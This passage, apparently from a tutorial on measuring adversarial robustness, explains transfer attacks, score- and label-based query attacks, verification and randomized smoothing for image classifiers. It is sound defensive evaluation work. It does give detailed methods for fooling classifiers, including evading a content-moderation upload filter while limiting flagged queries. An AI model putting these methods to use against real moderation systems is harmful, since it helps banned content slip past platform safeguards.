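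Random resizing can strengthen or weaken an attack, depending on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) varied only these two choices, again at 16/255 on ImageNet. With an ordinary surrogate, resizing raised average success on four undefended targets from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. They tentatively suggest that resizing always does some harm by shifting the gradient, and helps overall only when it also averages away noise. An adversarially trained surrogate has little noise to remove, because its gradient hardly changes direction when the image changes slightly. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100. Many attack packages turn resizing on by default, so a tester with an adversarially trained surrogate may run a weaker attack without knowing it.

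The choice of software affects results here as much as in white-box tests. For one pair of networks, nominally the same momentum attack scored 68.6% in one library and 42.2% in another. Jiang and Chen attribute the difference to different default step sizes, numbers of steps and input processing. Wang's group also advises testers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before submitting them, because rounding to whole pixel values can undo part of the change.

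### Transfer against defended networks

RobustBlack (Djilani and colleagues, revised February 2026) tests whether attacks that do well against ordinary networks also work against defended ones. The study ran thirteen attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, a quarter of the limit in Wang's benchmark. Nine were pure transfer attacks. The other four query the target, and two of those also use surrogates.

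One of the strongest attacks was LGV (large geometric vicinity), which continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way, and attacks them in random order. In the headline result, LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against plain adversarial training, a 2020 defence by Salman and colleagues. The two figures probably come from different architectures. The first is for an undefended ResNet-50, while the second is closest to a result for a defended ResNet-18. The conclusion still holds when both the undefended and defended models are ResNet-50s, where the rate falls from 90.11% to 2.92%.

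Djilani's group then tested nine defended networks from RobustBench. Against the strongest, a large transformer called Swin-L, LGV succeeded on 1.03% of images. Networks that ranked higher under AutoAttack generally ranked higher under black-box attacks too, with one exception. That network, which ranked second under AutoAttack, combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training against seven of the attacks. They suspect this happened because the ordinary half resembles the ordinary surrogates.

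The surrogates so far were all undefended. In a third experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained surrogate of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, which raised success against defended targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. GHOST, an attack that imitates many surrogates by randomly altering a single one, improved from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. LGV hardly improved, perhaps because its extra training removes the surrogate's robustness. BASES had the best result on Swin-L, 12.55%, up from 1.26% with ordinary surrogates. But BASES also queries the target to weight its surrogates, and one of its new surrogates was a smaller Swin network from the target's developers.

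Against the undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates did 35 points worse on average. This seems to contradict Jiang and Chen, whose robust surrogate beat the ordinary one by 32 points on undefended targets. The perturbation limit may account for much of the difference, because a robust surrogate has few errors for an attack to find within 4/255 but many more within 16/255. The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training also matters. At 16/255, Jiang and Chen attacked one undefended target using surrogate versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the perturbation limit used in adversarial training.

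| Limit in the surrogate's training | Success on the target |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

Making the surrogate slightly robust more than doubled attack success, but most of that gain disappeared at 8/255. A tester who doesn't know how the target was trained should therefore try ordinary, slightly robust and strongly robust surrogates. For targets that clean their inputs, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends a surrogate that is sensitive to only a compact set of pixels, because changes spread over many pixels are more likely to fall where the target smooths them away.

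RobustBlack's newest attacks date from 2022, so it doesn't include the methods that did best in Wang's benchmark. It covers only image classifiers, almost all of them strongly robust, and leaves out defences based on randomness or obfuscation. It also counts any change of class as a success, so its success rates can't be compared directly with Wang's.

### A guarantee of success, with conditions

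Transfer attacks ordinarily come with no assurance that they will find anything. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, set out to provide one. Their method does query the target, in order to build a surrogate for one particular image $x$:

1. Ask the target to label 300 images: $x$ and the 299 images closest to it among 10,000 random ones.
2. Train a small surrogate on those labels.
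3. Attack the surrogate near $x$, which gives a candidate $z_j$ in round $j$, and submit it to the target.
4. If the target agrees with the surrogate's wrong class, stop. Otherwise add $z_j$ and the target's answer to the training set, limit the next search to a smaller region around $z_j$, and return to step 2.

The region shrinks by at least a factor $t < 1$ in every round, so successive candidates end up very close together. Let $c$ be half the smallest gap between the surrogate's top two class scores on its training images, and let $\gamma$ be a bound on how fast its scores can change. The method must succeed by the time

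$$t^{\,n-1} \le \frac{c}{\epsilon\gamma},$$

where $n-1$ is the number of rounds. By then, the surrogate's scores can't change enough between $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$ to alter its class. The surrogate learned the target's answer at $z_{j-1}$, so it gives $z_j$ that same class. But $z_j$ is an adversarial example for the surrogate, so that class is wrong, and the target must already have misclassified $z_{j-1}$.

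The proof assumes that the surrogate fits all its training labels with a gap of at least $2c$, that one bound $\gamma$ holds in every round, and that the attack on the surrogate succeeds every time. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. If the target has no errors within the limit, the conclusion is false, so at least one assumption must be false. The method therefore can't prove that a network is vulnerable before it has found an error, and a failed run doesn't prove that the network is robust. Chistyakova and Pautov say the assumptions can be checked in practice, and they list weakening the last one as future work.

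They don't report $c$ or $\gamma$, so we don't know how many rounds the guarantee requires. With their settings of $t = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.125$, and invented values of $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10$, it would require 252 rounds. Their budget of 500 queries leaves 200 after the initial labelling.

The method found adversarial examples for all 100 test images in each setting. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with label-only access, it used an average of 488 queries per image. The average change was 0.153, or 39/255, which is nearly ten times the limit in RobustBlack and larger than the stated search radius of 0.125. Rival attacks also succeeded on every image in that setting, but with larger changes. Chistyakova and Pautov did not test defended networks, where the assumption about the surrogate would be hardest to meet.

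### What a low transfer rate supports

On the defended ResNet-50 in RobustBlack, the transfer attack LGV changed the predicted class of 2.92% of the images, while AutoAttack changed 43.84% at the same perturbation limit. A tester with only the transfer result would have missed most of these errors and had only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The low rate still gives some indication of how an outsider would do if they couldn't query the target and had no better surrogates or attacks than the tester.

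Two easy checks help to interpret a low success rate on the target. The tester should first report how often the attack fooled the surrogate itself, because an example that fails there was unlikely to work elsewhere. The tester should then try the same examples on an undefended network that was not used to make them. If they fail on that network too, the attack is probably weak. If they fool that network but not the target, the target resists this attack, though examples made on a surrogate trained more like the target might still fool it.

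A successful transfer is a proven error, so the tester can add it to the errors that white-box attacks found on the same images.

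## Black-box tests with queries: scores and labels

A transfer attack uses the target's output only to check the finished image. If the target accepts repeated queries, the tester can also use each output to choose the next change to the image. How much an output helps depends on whether it contains a score for every class or only the final label.

With scores, the tester can measure the margin. Many services return probabilities instead of raw scores, but logarithms recover the difference between any two raw scores:

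$$\log p_y - \log p_j = z_y - z_j.$$

Rounding can spoil this by hiding small changes in the margin, as when a service reports 1.00 for the correct class and 0.00 for all the others.

### Finite differences: ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the gradient by changing one input value at a time. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation without derivatives. For input value $i$, the attack moves a small distance $h$ in both directions and compares the results:

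$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in value $i$ alone. In the linear example with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, six queries return exactly those weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two per value. At ten milliseconds per query, this takes 50 minutes, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass. One-sided differences would halve the number of queries, but they are less accurate when the margin is curved.

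ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient in each iteration. It picks 128 values, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives and updates only those values. On ImageNet, it also reduces the number of unknowns to 3,072 by searching over a coarse noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges before adding it to the photograph. For difficult images, the attack later switches to a finer noise image and concentrates on the regions where the noise has already grown.

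On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, ZOO's untargeted attacks all succeeded, with an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. Two attacks that used a surrogate succeeded on 25% and 76% of images, but the surrogate's training started from only 150 images. On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images with a limit of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image. Its changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's. A targeted attack to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

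The attack also needs fine control over the input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, but neighbouring values in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, about 39 times $h$. A service that accepts only such files would receive the same image for both queries. The tester can raise $h$ to 1/255, but this makes the estimate somewhat less accurate.

### Random directions: NES and Bandits

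Instead of testing values separately, the attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) changes all of them at once in random directions. It uses natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method for optimising without derivatives. In the form that *Output Randomization* (2021) gives, the estimate from $n$ pairs of queries is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

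Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one per input value, and $\sigma$ sets how far the queries lie from $x$. A direction that raises the loss has a positive weight in the sum, and one that lowers it has a negative weight. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

Suppose that in the linear example the two random directions are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1)$. With the margin as $L$, the differences divided by $2\sigma$ are 1.5 and 3.5. Multiplying each by its direction and averaging gives

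$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1.5\,(1,1,1) + 3.5\,(1,-1,1)\big] = (2.5, -1, 2.5).$$

The sizes are inaccurate, but all three signs are correct, and a sign step uses only the signs. The estimate took four queries instead of six.

On a photograph, the method saves far more queries, but the estimate is far noisier. Fifty pairs take 100 queries instead of 301,056. If the margin is linear and all 150,528 weights have the same size, each component of the estimate has the correct sign only about 50.7% of the time. This slight advantage adds up over so many components, so a sign step along the estimate lowers the margin by about 5.6 times as much as random noise of the same size would typically move it. For $n$ pairs, the multiple is roughly $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. A step along the exact signs would lower the margin 69 times as much as the estimated one.

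An earlier version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), explains that NES works on the average loss over points around $x$ instead of the loss at $x$. This can help against a defence that rounds its inputs. On the rounding classifier from the section on masked gradients, ZOO's steps are too small to cross a rounding threshold, so every difference is zero. NES with $\sigma = 0.1$ often crosses one and gets a usable signal.

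*Prior Convictions* (2018) argues that a standard least-squares estimator covers the earlier methods and is, in a certain sense, optimal, so better results require extra information about the gradient. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the paper's Bandits attack carries its estimate over. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attack can change them together. Grouping pixels into 4 by 4 tiles reduces the number of unknowns for a 224 by 224 image from 150,528 to 9,408. The paper reports a two- to sixfold improvement in success rate and query efficiency over earlier methods.

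### Random search: Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradient estimates altogether. Their attack, which is also the score-based part of AutoAttack, makes a random change and keeps it if the margin falls. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
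2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ and give the whole square that shift from the original image.
3. Query the target. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new square, and otherwise restore the old values.
4. Stop if the target makes an error. If not, return to step 2.

Except in pixels near black or white, the attack always keeps every value at the edge of its allowed range, as the best attack on a linear margin also does. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On a 224 by 224 image, the side of the square goes from 50 pixels to 3.

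The square shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters across the image, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On an undefended ResNet-50, changing randomly scattered values with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the changed pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and also using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it to 91.

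The original comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, another attack in the table, estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Attack | Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| SignHunter | Inception v3 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
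| Square Attack | Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Bandits | ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| SignHunter | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

On a third network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images where the attack succeeded. A median of 11 queries would also fit within the limit of under 100 that some companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues set for outsiders.

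These averages include only successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on Inception v3, an attack called SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images on which SimBA failed. On the images where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. A fair report gives the failure rate next to the query count, or plots success against the number of queries.

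### Score-based attacks on robust networks

The query counts above are for undefended networks, and robust networks take many more. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained MNIST networks at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. On the network by Madry and colleagues, Square Attack left 88.25% of images correctly classified, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%. On a TRADES network it left 92.58%, a stronger attack than the white-box record of 93.33%. Each image that survived took a million queries, in 50 runs of 20,000. An outsider is unlikely to get that many, so these results show that the attack is useful for measuring robustness, not that a remote attacker could do the same.

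Score-based attacks can also give very different results on the same network. On Madry's network under an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5, where masking makes PGD unreliable, accuracy after 10,000 queries per image was 2.4% with Square Attack, 32.4% with Bandits and 94.9% with SignHunter. SignHunter searches only among changes that move every value by the same amount, which suits an $\ell_\infty$ limit but excludes most changes that an $\ell_2$ limit allows. Testing with SignHunter alone would have made the network appear highly robust.

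Results from a more recent robust model show how input size affects these tests. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a detector that scores each frame of a surveillance video for unusual events. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that an unusual frame scores higher than a normal one. On the UCF Crime videos, AUROC was 80.2% without an attack. With perturbations limited to 0.5/255, it was 78.7% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 72.1% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure doesn't show how much Square Attack contributed.

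Nafez and colleagues also say that tests with black-box attacks confirm the detector's robustness. That result would be weak evidence if the attacks estimate gradients, because such attacks may fail on a fragile detector too. A video of 100 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 15 million values, so a full two-sided gradient estimate needs about 30 million queries. By the same calculation as before, an NES step from 50 pairs of queries lowers a linear margin by about 1/690 as much as a step along the exact signs of the gradient.

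### From scores to labels: the Boundary Attack

If the target returns only the final label, the tester can't see the margin shrink. Almost any small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label the same, so the labels don't show which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting from an input the network already gets wrong and moving towards the original.

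An untargeted attack starts from an image of random noise. At each step, it first makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the target still gives a wrong label, the attack moves slightly closer to the original and queries again, keeping the new point only if the label is still wrong. When the sideways moves are small enough for the decision boundary to look flat, about half of them should still give a wrong label. The attack therefore shortens these moves when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them otherwise. It adjusts the size of its moves towards the original in a similar way, and has converged when that size reaches zero.

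On 20 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a fast gradient attack, used 7 forward and 37 backward. The Boundary Attack's median squared change was less than half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, but somewhat larger than DeepFool's. All three typically change a pixel value by far less than one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would probably undo most of the change. An attack can stop much earlier if its changes only need to be hard to see. In one targeted example, the changed image was clearly recognisable as the original cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

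Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial services from the company Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. They found these harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the adversarial images had slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every move that ends on the non-adversarial side of the decision boundary, although these failed moves also give information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which uses the failed moves as well. It repeatedly searches for the boundary, estimates the direction that leads across it, and steps in that direction.

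The search starts with the line segment between the original image and a misclassified one. At each step, the attack queries the midpoint and keeps the half with one correctly classified end and one misclassified end. After $k$ queries, the remaining piece is $1/2^k$ of the original segment, so ten queries locate a boundary point to within 1/1024 of the segment's length.

For the direction estimate, the attack queries $B$ points at a small distance $\delta$ from the boundary point $x_t$, each in a random direction $u_b$ of length 1. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the target misclassifies the point and $-1$ if it doesn't. The estimate is

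$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b.$$

The full version subtracts the average of the $\phi_b$ from each $\phi_b$, which reduces noise when most of the points fall on the same side.

To illustrate one round, suppose the attack on the linear example's original input, $(0.3, 0.5, 0.4)$, starts from the misclassified point $(0.3, 1.0, 0.4)$, where the margin is −0.20.

- **Search.** The midpoint has a margin of 0.05, so the target still classifies it correctly and the boundary lies in the farther half. Ten queries lead to approximately $(0.3, 0.8, 0.4)$, where the margin is zero. The $\ell_2$ distance to the original is 0.30.
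- **Direction.** Suppose the four random directions, before scaling to length 1, are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$. Only the last leads to an error. Adding it and subtracting the other three gives $(-4, 0, 0)$, so the estimate is to lower the first value. The ideal direction, $-w = (-2, 1, -0.5)$, is about 29 degrees away.
- **Step.** The first step is as long as the current distance, 0.30, and leads to $(0.0, 0.8, 0.4)$. The target misclassifies that point. If it didn't, the attack would halve the step and try again.

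Another ten queries between this point and the original find the boundary near $(0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$. The distance is now 0.141, compared with 0.131 for the nearest possible error. The whole round, including the second search, took 25 queries and used no scores.

For a linear margin, labels at the boundary are about as informative as scores. With 150,528 equal weights, 100 labels give the correct sign for 50.8% of the values, while NES with 50 pairs gives 50.7%. Label-only attacks need extra queries mainly to return to the boundary and stay close to it.

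Ten halvings aren't enough for HopSkipJump on a photograph, because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set $\delta$ to the current distance divided by the number of input values. After ten halvings, the boundary point could be off by 1/1024 of the distance, which is much larger than $\delta$. All the nearby points would then probably get the same label, and the estimate would be useless. Their $\ell_2$ setting for a 224 by 224 image requires 26 halvings. The first direction estimate uses 100 queries and later ones use more, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds.

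The next table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance that each attack reached on undefended ResNets in their untargeted tests.

| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

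On ImageNet, HopSkipJump found adversarial images closer to the originals with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks, which must make the network predict a chosen class, are much harder. HopSkipJump's median distance for these was 10.95 with 20,000 queries. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images in ten classes.

### When some queries cost more than others

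A query count treats all queries as equally expensive. This is reasonable for a service that charges a fixed fee for each image, but not for a filter that blocks forbidden uploads. If someone uploads an ordinary holiday photograph, nothing happens. If the filter flags an upload as pornographic, the platform may suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore separate the two kinds of query:

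$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Every query costs $c_0$, and each query that the classifier flags costs an extra $c_{\text{flagged}}$. Flagging depends on the classifier's decision, not on the query's true content, so a successful adversarial example is never flagged.

They measured both quantities for several label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the image's original class as the flagged class. They ran the $\ell_2$ attacks until the median distance was 10, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacks until it was 8/255. RayS, in the last row, is an $\ell_\infty$ attack that flips the sign of the change in one rectangle at a time.

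| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

About half of HopSkipJump's queries are flagged because a flat boundary divides its random points evenly. Under $\ell_2$, the Boundary Attack makes 2.6 times as many total queries as HopSkipJump but four times as many flagged ones. Even RayS, which needs the fewest queries of any attack in the table, triggers the filter 244 times, which few platforms would tolerate from one account.

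The best way to search for the boundary can also change. Halving the segment between the original and a misclassified input ten times takes ten queries, and the classifier flags five of them on average. Alternatively, the attacker can start at the misclassified end and move toward the original in steps of 1/1024 of the segment, stopping at the first flag. That takes about 512 queries on average, but only one is flagged. The stepwise search is better if the attacker would rather make about 125 extra queries than trigger one more flag.

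It is hard to know how much each kind of query hinders an attacker, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers decide how to weight them. The counts still leave out some obstacles, since a platform may also look for runs of similar uploads, flagged or not. Debenedetti and colleagues also found a commercial detector of adult images much harder to evade than the research networks. They suspect this is because the detector accepts only whole-number pixel values, while most label-only attacks rely on changes much smaller than one unit.

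### Which attack to use

The choice depends on what the target returns, on the kind of input and on whether the test has a fixed limit.

| Situation | Attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, images, fixed limit | Square Attack | Fewest failures and usually fewest queries in the original comparison, and no need for a gradient |
| Scores, an input with few values | ZOO | An accurate gradient is affordable: 20 values need only 40 queries |
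| Scores, a large input without image structure | NES | It makes no assumption that neighbouring values belong together |
| Scores, an input whose neighbouring values have similar gradients | Bandits | It uses that similarity, and is worth adding if Square Attack stalls |
| Labels only, smallest change | HopSkipJump | It gets much closer than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries |
| Labels only, ample queries | Boundary Attack | It has few settings and works with larger random moves, so it makes a useful second check |
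| Labels only, $\ell_\infty$, few queries or costly flags | RayS | It used the fewest total and flagged queries in the comparison above |

The table is for testers who have no usable gradients. A tester who has them should run a white-box attack first, then Square Attack on the images the model still classifies correctly, as AutoAttack does.

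## Combining the results and stating what they prove

Each attack produces a list of images on which it fooled the network. An image counts as robust only if every attack failed on it, because a single adversarial example proves an error, whichever attack found it. The tester therefore takes the union of the lists and never averages the accuracies.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. A white-box attack makes it misclassify 420 of these 900. A query attack with the same perturbation limit makes it misclassify 300, including 15 that the network still classified correctly under the white-box attack.

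| | Query attack broke it | Query attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack broke it | 285 | 135 | 420 |
| White-box attack failed | 15 | 465 | 480 |
| Total | 300 | 600 | 900 |

Together the attacks broke 435 images. The network still classifies 465 correctly, so its robust accuracy on this sample is at most 46.5%. The white-box attack by itself leaves accuracy at 48%, and the black-box attack leaves it at 60%. Their average, 54%, is the wrong upper bound to report, because the white-box attack alone gives a lower one.

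The totals aren't enough to compute the joint figure. If a report gave only the 420 and the 300, the attacks could have broken anywhere from 420 images (complete overlap) to 720 (no overlap), so the upper bound could range from 48% down to 18%.

The 15 images also show that the white-box attack missed errors, a warning sign of masked gradients or a weak attack. The tester should improve that attack and rerun it on all 480 images it failed to break, since it may have missed errors on the other 465 too.

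To save time, a tester can run the query attack only on those 480 images. The joint result stays the same, but the query attack's measured success rate becomes 15 out of 480, or 3%. An outsider who used only the query attack would break 300 out of 900, or 33%, so estimating that outsider's success rate requires running the attack on all 900 images.

Combining results from several attacks makes sense only if they all targeted the same network and used the same images, norm and perturbation limit. A randomised network may misclassify an image by chance during a long attack, so the tester should resubmit each supposed adversarial example with new random draws and use a rule chosen in advance to decide whether it counts as a failure.

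### Adding a lower bound

More attacks can only lower the 46.5%. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a particular image causes an error. If the tester can certify 310 of the remaining 465 images, robust accuracy on this sample is at least 31.0% and at most 46.5%. The other 155 images are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and others may be robust even though the proof method is too weak to show it. With sampling error, the range for photographs of this kind widens to roughly 28% to 50%.

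No image should be both broken by an attack and certified as robust. If one is, the tester can rerun the adversarial example in seconds. If it still fools the network, the certificate is wrong or applies to a slightly different network. This check can't detect a false certificate for an image that no attack has broken.

### Verification: bounding the margin

A verifier tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every allowed change. It calculates a lower bound on the margin from the network's parameters, so it needs white-box access. The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear steps, most often the ReLU, which turns a value $t$ into $\max(t, 0)$. Take a margin that depends on one change $t$ between −0.1 and 0.1:

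$$m(t) = 0.03 - 0.5t + \max(t, 0).$$

The true minimum is 0.03, at $t = 0$, so the network is always right. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest value of each term separately. The term $-0.5t$ can fall to −0.05 and the ReLU to 0, which gives a bound of −0.02, too low to prove that the network is always right. The two terms don't reach their lowest values at the same $t$, since $-0.5t$ is lowest at $t = 0.1$, where the ReLU is 0.1.

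Linear bound propagation keeps track of the dependence on $t$. It replaces the ReLU with a straight line $\alpha t$ that never lies above it, where $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1:

$$m(t) \ge 0.03 + (\alpha - 0.5)\,t.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is again −0.02. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.03, which is exact and proves that the network is right.

The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises such slopes throughout a network by gradient ascent. If the bound is still too low, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. In the example, one case is $t \ge 0$ and the other is $t < 0$, and the ReLU is exactly a straight line in each. The β refers to the way the verifier includes these case conditions in its bounds. Splitting on 30 ReLUs can produce more than a billion cases, although the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive. If it resolves every case, it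 has either a proof or an adversarial example, but it often runs out of time first.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided problem, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

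α,β-CROWN also won the year before. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples in the main track, and the judges counted none of its answers as incorrect.

SobolBox, a black-box entrant that year, shows why sampling can't replace a proof. It evaluates the network at many points, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found rule out a violation. The judges counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with seven for the six other tools combined. SobolBox's own description calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound".

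Verifiers that calculate bounds can also be wrong. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so a verifier that claims to have proved one of the benchmark's properties probably has a bug. Talluri reports that the benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, but accepting a certificate requires trusting the verifier's software. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to supply proofs.

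Rounding causes another problem because many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, while the network itself runs with limited precision. In 2025, some counterexamples caused an error on one machine but not on another. When the judges also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, SobolBox's count of incorrect answers rose from 55 to 437. The counts for two bound-based tools also rose, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

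That tolerance was questionable because relaxing a problem can create a counterexample where the original had none. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to stay exactly within its limits. If the output is outside its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof. Testers can avoid most such disputes by certifying an image only if the lower bound on its margin is clearly larger than the expected rounding error.

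### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without the parameters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to $x$. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value. If $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

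$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error. In the three-value example from the white-box tests, the margin was 0.30 and the nearest error was 0.131 away under $\ell_2$. If there are only two classes and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the noise gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.229, so $f$ returns the correct class on 90.5% of draws. With $p_A = 0.905$ and $p_B = 0.095$, the formula gives $R = 0.131$, which matches the true distance. For other classifiers the true distance may be larger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

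The tester has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. In the published procedure, the tester guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 more to calculate a cautious lower limit on $p_A$. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the top class and $\sigma$ is 0.25, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 0.57.

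The certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001, so each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, or at most one such failure per 1,000 images on average. The number of samples also limits the radius the procedure can certify. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about $3.8\sigma$, even if every copy gets the same class.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as $f$, the best results were as follows.

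| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
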